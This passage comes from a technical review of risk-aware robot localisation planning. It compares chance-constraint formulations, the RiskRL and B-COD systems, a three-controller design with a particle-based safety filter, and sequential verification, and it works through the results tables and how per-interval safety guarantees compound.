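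A limit at the start protects the average over many runs, so a planner can accept a rare bad outcome in order to localise. With a limit at every belief, the particular robot is protected whenever it makes a decision, and an operator doesn't have to watch a rover drive into a tunnel it has already identified as rocky. Zhitnikov and Indelman's ε suggests a compromise, in which the limit on remaining risk must hold in all but a small share of runs. The robot ends up on the shelf in 1.96% of runs, so an ε of 0.02 would let it set out. But in up to 2% of runs, the same ε would also let a rover take an action that it predicts will destroy it.

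None of these limits takes into account whether a safe option remains. The robot on the shelf has none left, while the rover in front of the rocky tunnel has one and passes it up for a higher reward. A planner could keep the limit on the whole run and also require that, at each later belief, the robot take an action that meets the remaining budget if one exists, and the least dangerous action otherwise. This would allow the first look past the ledge and still keep the rover out of tunnel A. ARCS already falls back on the lowest-cost action when nothing meets the budget, but it then treats the situation as inadmissible and discards every plan that could lead there.

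## 2024 to 2026: robots that choose when and where to localise

The robot by the ledge only has to localise at the start of its run. An underwater vehicle has to keep localising because its position estimate drifts as it moves, but surfacing for a fix interrupts its search. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls localisation active when the robot chooses its actions explicitly to reduce uncertainty about its position. Earlier work on active localisation mostly dealt with where a robot should go or look, but in 2024 a group at the University of Maryland began to study when it should localise.

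### When to stop for a fix

Williams, Torshizi and Tokekar (2024), in *When to Localize?*, consider a vehicle that can either move on towards its goal or stop to localise. The planner looks for the policy that takes the fewest fixes while keeping the probability of failure within a limit ĉ:

minimise the number of fixes subject to Pr[failure] ≤ ĉ

Taking a position fix can be dangerous, because a submersible may have to surface in a busy shipping lane. Before the submersible reaches the lane, the planner has to predict how far the vehicle will have drifted by the time it can safely surface again.

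A calculation shows the trade-off between fixes and failures. Suppose a vehicle must make twelve moves through a tunnel three cells wide, starting in the middle. On each move, it has an 80% chance of going straight, a 10% chance of drifting one cell left and a 10% chance of drifting one cell right. It hits a wall if it drifts two cells from the middle. After a fix, it returns to the middle without further risk.

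| Moves between fixes | Fixes in the tunnel | Probability of hitting a wall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| No fixes | 0 | 0.42 |

Five fixes leave the probability just above the 10% limit, and a sixth lowers it to 9.6%. The same drift would be harmless in open water, so a vehicle that took a fix after every second move would waste most of its fixes there.

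Williams and colleagues planned with CC-POMCP, the tree search that adjusts a penalty weight as it runs. Shek, Torshizi and colleagues (2024) report in a second paper called *When to Localize?* that this planner took about 20 seconds to choose each action and over 20 minutes to follow a path of 55 waypoints. It also needed accurate models of the vehicle's motion and sensors, and often failed to reach the goal when the motion was noisier.

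Shek and colleagues therefore moved most of the computation to a training phase before the mission. Their system, RiskRL, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error in simulated runs. A particle filter tracks the vehicle's possible positions and reduces them to two numbers: the share of particles that have hit an obstacle and the number of steps from the middle of these positions to the goal. A neural network with a memory of earlier steps uses these numbers to decide whether to move or localise. Because the numbers do not describe any particular map, the network can work on maps it has never seen. Each decision takes at most 20 milliseconds. RiskRL depends less on models, but its particle filter still needs a model of how the vehicle drifts.

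The training reward is −1 for each fix and 0 for each move. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a discounted sum and cannot directly handle a limit on the probability of ever failing, so Shek and colleagues replace the limit with a stricter condition. If the sum continues indefinitely, the condition is

Σₜ γᵗ Pr[safe at step t] ≥ 1/(1 − γ) − ĉγᵀ

where T is the last step of the run. A vehicle that was certain to stay safe would reach 1/(1 − γ), so the discounted probabilities of failure may add up to at most ĉγᵀ. Each failure up to step T has a weight of at least γᵀ. The undiscounted probabilities therefore add up to at most ĉ, and by the union bound the probability of any failure is also at most ĉ. During training, the program adjusts a penalty weight to meet the condition, much as CC-POMCP does during its search.

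The condition severely restricts early risk. The experiments use γ = 0.9, so γᵀ is about 0.003 for a run of 55 steps. If ĉ is 0.4, a 0.12% chance of failure at the first step uses up the whole allowance, while at the last step the chance could be 40%. This matters little for a vehicle that knows where it starts and becomes uncertain later, but a robot that has to take its risk first, such as the one by the ledge, could hardly ever meet the condition.

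The tests used grid maps. The vehicle knew the map and its starting position, so its uncertainty came from drift, which had the same probabilities as in the tunnel example. Fixes were exact in the main comparison. In a separate test, a fix gave the true cell 68% of the time and each of the eight neighbouring cells 4% of the time. Shek and colleagues found that this noise hardly affected the results.

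RiskRL was trained on one map for 12 hours and tested on two harder maps, with start and goal chosen at random at least 50 cells apart. It was compared with CC-POMCP, fixed schedules that took a position fix after every two or every three moves, a rule that took a fix whenever the estimated probability of collision passed a threshold, and ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of 256 for a collision. On the training map, RiskRL did no better than the fixed schedules. On the new maps, it reached the goal in 57% and 61% of 100 runs each, compared with 31% and 29% for the best alternatives. The paper describes this as an improvement of at least 26%, meaning percentage points; RiskRL succeeded about twice as often as the best alternatives. It took only slightly more fixes than the schedule with one after every three moves.

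The timing of the fixes probably explains much of the difference. Ordinary reinforcement learning tended to localise near obstacles and turns, by which time many particles and some of the vehicles had already collided. RiskRL spread its fixes along the whole path, with more of them near obstacles.

It is less clear whether RiskRL kept to its limit, because Shek and colleagues describe their threshold of 0.4 in two ways. In one place they call it the allowed probability of failure, which RiskRL exceeded on one of the new maps, where 43% of runs failed. Elsewhere they write that a higher threshold makes the vehicle more cautious, which would make sense if 0.4 were the required probability of success. RiskRL would have met that requirement on both maps, but few owners would send an expensive vehicle on a mission with a four in ten chance of failure.

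### Switching on only the sensors a robot needs

A robot may also be able to localise without interrupting its journey, at the cost of the energy that its sensors use. Puthumanaillam, Penumarti and colleagues (2025), in *Belief-Conditioned One-Step Diffusion*, developed a planner called B-COD for a robotic boat with five kinds of sensor. At each step the planner chooses a short path and the sensors to keep on. It minimises energy use while limiting how often the position error may exceed a threshold η:

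Pr[position error > η] ≤ ε at every step

The path comes from a diffusion model, a neural network that learns from examples to turn random noise into a plausible path. Such networks usually remove the noise in many small steps, but this one is trained to do it in one, which takes about 10 milliseconds. Its inputs are an image of the boat's belief, the local map, the goal and a list of the sensors in use. It outputs a position for each waypoint and an estimate of the uncertainty there.

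A second network decides which sensors to power. Its input is the average error over the worst 5% of the waypoints. On a path of eight waypoints, this is in effect the error at the worst one. Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested the system for 50 laps of a lake that was not used in training, with η set to 2 metres.

| Choice of sensors | Goals reached | Collisions | Energy used |
|---|---|---|---|
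| All sensors always on | 100% | 0.5% | 100% |
| B-COD | 97.9% | 0.9% | 42.3% |
| B-COD with the average error instead of the worst | 79.6% | 12.4% | 60.1% |
| Sensor with the largest expected drop in entropy | 89.9% | 6.1% | 49.8% |
| Hand-written rules | 47.3% | 22.3% | 61.2% |

Using the average error made the system worse on every measure in the table. Most of a path may run through open water, where the error hardly matters, so an average can hide a large error at the one waypoint next to a buoy. Choosing the sensor with the largest expected drop in entropy led to more collisions than B-COD did, which fits the earlier point that entropy does not reflect what the information is for.

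In another trial the researchers switched off the boat's laser scanner 30 seconds before it entered a narrow passage beside a fountain. The predicted error rose from 0.6 to 1.8 metres. The scheduler turned on both cameras and a water-quality sensor, which brought the predicted error down to 0.8 metres. It switched them off once the boat was through.

The limit applies to position error, so it controls the probability of a collision only indirectly. An error of 2 metres that is harmless in the middle of a lake may be fatal beside a buoy, but the designer sets one threshold for both places. Puthumanaillam and colleagues also warn that the predicted errors may be too low in weather, lighting conditions or sensor faults that the training data did not cover. On one stretch of open water, the system predicted an error of 1.85 metres when the true error was 2.0.

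### Three controllers for a robot that starts lost

The Maryland vehicle starts from a known position, and the boat on the lake can usually improve its estimate by switching on another sensor. A robot that starts lost may have to travel before it can learn anything about its position, without knowing which directions are safe. Vahs and colleagues, whose reach and avoid requirements appeared in the first section, designed a controller for this case.

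They argue that a single tree search is a poor fit because parts of the problem run on different time scales. A robot has to correct its motion many times a second to stay out of a forbidden region, but it has to look many seconds ahead to decide whether to go to a distant wall and localise there. Shortening the search's time steps lets the robot react faster but limits how far ahead it can look. They therefore divide the work between three controllers, each of which modifies the previous one's command.

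The first controller steers the mean of the belief towards the goal, as if the robot were certain to be at that mean. The second changes this command as little as possible while still gathering enough information, which requires a measure of uncertainty. Entropy does not work well with a particle filter because all N particles have the same weight after resampling, so the usual approximation of the entropy equals log N however spread out they are. Vahs and colleagues instead use the radius of a ball around the mean. With 2,000 particles and a required probability of 95%, the radius is the distance from the mean to the 1,901st closest particle. The robot counts as localised when this radius is below a chosen size ε.

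The ball can be large for a long time before it shrinks. A robot that sets off for a distant wall learns nothing on the way, so a controller that looks only one step ahead has no reason to start. The second controller therefore uses a control Lyapunov function, a standard tool for proving that a system will reach a target. The function W(b) is positive for every belief in which the robot is not localised, and at each of these beliefs some command must reduce it. In one version, the expected reduction must satisfy

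E[W(next belief)] ≤ W(b) − min(W(b), η)

for a chosen rate η, which has nothing to do with the boat's error threshold. The robot will then localise within about W(b₀)/η measurements on average, where b₀ is the initial belief. In a second version, W must shrink by a fixed proportion at each measurement.

Such a Lyapunov function is hard to write down for a belief made of thousands of particles, so Vahs and colleagues learn it. If a program loses one point for every step until it has localised, the negative of its best expected score is roughly the number of steps it still needs, and the best action reduces that number. Their reward also subtracts the current uncertainty. They prove that the negative of the optimal score is a valid Lyapunov function under certain conditions, but training yields only an approximation. In a simple test with two particles, the approximation met the required reduction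 in 95% of the beliefs they sampled, and every simulated run still localised.

The third controller is a safety filter. Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023) had introduced filters of this kind in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, for robots that track their position with an extended Kalman filter. A control barrier function limits how fast a system may approach a forbidden region, so that it slows down before it gets there. The 2026 filter applies this limit to particles. Many times a second, it finds the command closest to the one it receives for which the safest

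p = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − δ̄)⌉

particles all obey the limit, where δ̄ is the allowed risk between one measurement and the next and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 8,000 particles and δ̄ = 0.01, it protects 7,921 of them and ignores the 79 in most danger. It also remembers how close each particle has come to the forbidden region since the last measurement, so a particle that enters the region and leaves again still counts as a failure.

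### The best view is at the edge of the forbidden region

The first test is a variant of the light-dark problem. The robot starts at a uniformly random position between −10 and 10 on a line. Its goal is to reach a position within one unit of the origin, and every position from 10 upwards is forbidden. Its sensor is most accurate at 10, the edge of the forbidden region.

If the robot moved 5 units right, towards the light, without learning anything on the way, a quarter of its possible starting points would put it in the forbidden region. It can do better by moving a little and using its readings. If it were near 10, its sensor would be accurate and report a position near 10. A reading far from 10 therefore rules out the most dangerous particles, and the filter can let the robot move further right.

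Vahs and colleagues ran 100 simulations with each planner. Two of the planners, CPOMCPOW and CPFT-DPW, were tree searches for constrained POMDPs. CPFT-DPW uses a small particle filter at each node in the tree.

| Planner | Reached the goal | Stayed safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPOMCPOW, time step 1 | 72% | 69% | 40% |
| CPOMCPOW, time step 0.1 | 52% | 86% | 47% |
| CPFT-DPW, time step 1 | 90% | 35% | 35% |
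| CPFT-DPW, time step 0.1 | 66% | 79% | 56% |
| Goal controller only | 51% | 100% | 51% |
| Goal controller and safety filter | 51% | 100% | 51% |
| Goal and information controllers, no filter | 100% | 3% | 3% |
| All three controllers | 99% | 100% | 99% |

Without the filter, the robot always localised and reached the goal, but it entered the forbidden region in 97 of the 100 runs. With the filter, it could approach the same light safely. Shorter time steps made both tree searches safer but less likely to reach the goal, as expected from the argument about time scales. The best tree search succeeded in 56% of runs, which is hard to distinguish from the 51% for a controller that did not try to gather information.

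The second test is two-dimensional, and the sensor measures only the distance to an antenna, so a single accurate reading leaves the robot with a ring of possible positions. All three controllers together succeeded in 95% of runs. Without the filter the rate fell to 40%, and with the goal controller alone it was 33%. With the goal controller and the filter but no information gathering, the robot stayed safe in 98% of runs but reached the goal in only 5%. Its belief about its position remained too imprecise for the filter to let it proceed, so it mostly did not move. Neither tree search ever reached the goal.

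The comparison gave the new controller several advantages. The tree searches maximise expected reward under a limit on expected cost, but the task is defined by two probabilities. Vahs and colleagues therefore had to convert it into a reward that penalised distance to the goal and a cost based on distance to the forbidden region. A planner can do well on that objective and still do badly on the original task. The tree searches also used settings from an earlier paper and planned from scratch during each run, while the information controller had been trained in each environment beforehand. ConstrainedZero would have been a closer match because it also trains in advance and limits the probability of failure directly, but it was not among the baselines. The strongest evidence for the design therefore comes from the tests in which removing either the filter or the information controller ruined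 the result.

These tests are closer to the ledge problem than the version in which ConstrainedZero could reach the light without danger. But the robot on the line is in danger only because it does not know where it is, so it can approach the light gradually and become safer as it learns its position. A safety filter could only allow or forbid a trip past the ledge, not make it safer.

### Localising by bumping into walls

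In the third test the robot can localise only by touching a wall. Its sensor reports either a bump or no bump, and is wrong 1% of the time. Touching a wall is harmless, but the robot may have to pass forbidden regions on the floor to reach a wall.

The robot can choose between several walls, so the researchers used this test to study how strictly the controller should require early information. A large η forces W to fall quickly, so the robot must localise soon, while a small η means it can head for the goal and localise at a wall along the way. For comparison, they tried a simple rule that makes the robot localise fully before it turns towards the goal. Each row of the table covers 100 simulations, and path lengths are averages over successful runs.

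| Controller | Reached the goal | Stayed safe | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localise fully, then go | 95% | 97% | 7.54 m |
| η = 2 | 96% | 97% | 7.19 m |
| η = 1 | 96% | 97% | 7.12 m |
| η = 0.4 | 97% | 88% | 4.22 m |
| η = 0.1 | 82% | 89% | 3.07 m |

Lowering η from 1 to 0.4 shortened the path by about 40%, but the share of unsafe runs rose from 3% to 12%. A robot that localises early makes a detour, but it then passes the forbidden regions with a narrower belief than a robot that delays. At η = 0.1, the robot also began to miss its goal. By the formula above, it might need 800 measurements to localise, which would take 160 seconds at five per second, and the simulation stopped after 10 seconds. With η at 1 or 2, the new controller did about as well as the simple rule, so its main advantage here is that the designer can choose a point between the two extremes.

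The information controller and the filter can also conflict. In one run, the robot started from a uniform belief and bumped into the right-hand wall. Its belief then split into several clusters, one of them partly inside the goal. The goal controller tried to move the robot north-east, but the filter cancelled the motion because it would have taken many of the other particles through a forbidden region. The robot remained safe but stood still until time ran out, without reducing its uncertainty about its position.

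The robot can recognise this situation because W stops falling. Vahs and colleagues added a rule for it. If the robot has gathered no information for more than a second, it ignores the goal and moves in the direction that reduces W fastest, still subject to the filter. In their example, the robot got free and reached the goal. They do not claim that the rule always works, and they report no success rate for it. The rule needs the filter to allow at least one informative direction, so a robot that had only the ledge to look from would still be stuck.

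Because W depends on the walls and not on the goal, the robot can reuse W for other tasks. In one further simulation, the robot had to drive in a circle around the forbidden regions. The researchers replaced the goal controller and adapted the filter but did not retrain W, and the robot completed the task from two initial beliefs unlike those in training.

They also tested the system on a physical platform that floats on air bearings over a smooth floor, imitating weightlessness in two dimensions. In the test scenario, a robot inside a spacecraft has lost the use of its cameras and must find its way to a repair station. The platform detected bumps with its motion sensor, but an external motion-capture system supplied its velocity, with added noise, so it was not navigating by touch alone. The filter ran 50 times a second with 8,000 particles, and the researchers had learned W entirely in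 simulation.

In the first scenario, the repair station lay behind a narrow corridor. The robot bumped into the top wall after 12 seconds, which reduced its vertical uncertainty enough for it to enter the corridor. After passing through, it touched a second wall at 41 seconds to reduce its horizontal uncertainty, and could then confirm that it had arrived. In the second scenario, two runs began with the same belief but from different true positions. In one, the robot needed a single bump against the top wall. In the other, it bumped into the left wall first, was still too uncertain of its vertical position, and went on to the top wall. These runs show that the computation is fast enough for a real robot and that the robot adapts its search to the contacts it senses. They give little indication of how often it would fail, because there is no success rate over many trials.

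### What a guarantee for each interval is worth

The filter's guarantee covers the time between two measurements. If it can always find a permitted command, and the particles are independent samples from the true belief, the robot stays safe over that interval with probability at least 1 − δ̄. For a run with M intervals, Vahs and colleagues multiply these probabilities:

Pr[safe for the whole run] ≥ (1 − δ̄)ᴹ

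This number falls quickly as the number of intervals grows. A 10-second run with five measurements a second has 50 intervals. In the first two tests the level was 0.99 per interval, which guarantees only a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, of staying safe for the whole run. In the bumping test the level was 0.9, and the guarantee drops to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, which is too low to be of practical use.

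To find the level that a given run needs, set (1 − δ̄)ᴹ equal to 1 − δ, where δ is the risk allowed over the whole run, and solve for δ̄:

δ̄ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/M)

For δ = 0.05 and 50 intervals, δ̄ is about 0.001, so the filter could ignore only seven of 8,000 particles. The bumping robot could not have worked under such a limit. Vahs and colleagues set its level at 0.9 because, given its initial belief, a stricter level would have kept it from moving at all. As in the ledge example, the robot had to accept a higher risk at the start in order to localise.

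The formula also gives every interval the same share of the risk, like the even split that kept the ledge robot from taking its first look. The bumping robot probably needs its loose level only until it has touched a wall or two. If it used 0.9 for the first two seconds and 0.999 for the other eight, the guarantee would rise from 0.005 to about 0.33, which is still poor. A planner could go further and lower δ̄ as the belief narrows, using a remaining risk budget to track the total.

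In the simulations, the robots were far safer than guaranteed. The bumping robot stayed safe in 97% of runs at the better settings, which corresponds to an average risk of about 0.06% per interval, compared with the allowed 10%. The guarantee multiplies the safety probabilities of the intervals, which assumes that the robot may face the full allowed risk again in each one. For much of a run, the robot is far from any forbidden region and the filter has nothing to correct. When the filter ignores some particles, they may be the same ones each time. If it ignores the same tenth of the possible starting positions in all 50 intervals, only one robot in ten enters a forbidden region over the whole run.

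However, the observed rates apply only to the maps, noise and starting beliefs in the tests. They do not replace the missing guarantee, because the main reason to want one is to cover untested cases.

The product also rests on Vahs and colleagues' assumption that if a belief is safe enough just before a measurement, it is safe enough just after it. This is a strong assumption for a robot that moves to change its belief. Suppose 99% of the probability is on open floor and 1% is on positions in a forbidden region next to a wall. The filter at a level of 0.99 may ignore that 1%. If the sensor then reports a bump, which is 99 times more likely next to the wall than on the open floor, the probability of being in the forbidden region jumps from 1% to 50%. The probability of such a bump is only about 2%, and the risk averaged over all readings stays at 1%. But when it happens, the filter has to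 act on a belief that is already far over its limit.

The researchers write that they never saw this in their simulations or experiments. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, derive an explicit condition under which measurement updates preserve safety, so a designer need not assume that they do. Their filter handles uncertainty about moving objects around the robot, and they tested it in simulation and underwater. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) also combines a safety filter with conformal prediction, and proves a guarantee for the true state that holds with high probability over a finite horizon.

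A planner can avoid the compounding by dividing one error allowance over the whole run at the outset. *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* does this for a robot that has to check whether the cells in front of it are free. It divides a total error probability of δ = 0.05 among the cells of the map instead of among the measurements. For each cell, it adds up the evidence from all readings and certifies the cell as free once the evidence passes a threshold. The threshold is set so that the probability of an occupied cell ever passing it is at most that cell's share of the allowance. The robot can therefore take any number of readings without using up more of the allowance.

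This requires few sensor readings. On a map of 512 by 512 cells, each cell is allowed an error probability of about two in ten million, so the evidence has to reach ln(512² / 0.05), or about 15.5. With the medium level of sensor noise in the tests, each reading of a free cell adds about 2.5 on average, so six or seven readings are usually enough. A map with ten times as many cells would need only about one more, because the threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of cells. In 324 simulated missions, the robot had no collisions and used 45% fewer scans than a robot that always took four scans before moving.

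The method works because the map is static, so repeated readings of a cell all measure the same free or occupied state, and because the robot knows exactly where it is. A lost robot does not know which cell a reading belongs to, and as it moves and drifts, it faces new risks that past readings do not cover. Even with a known position, the method depends on errors averaging out over repeated readings. When each cell's readings had a constant bias, the robot completed none of 54 missions.
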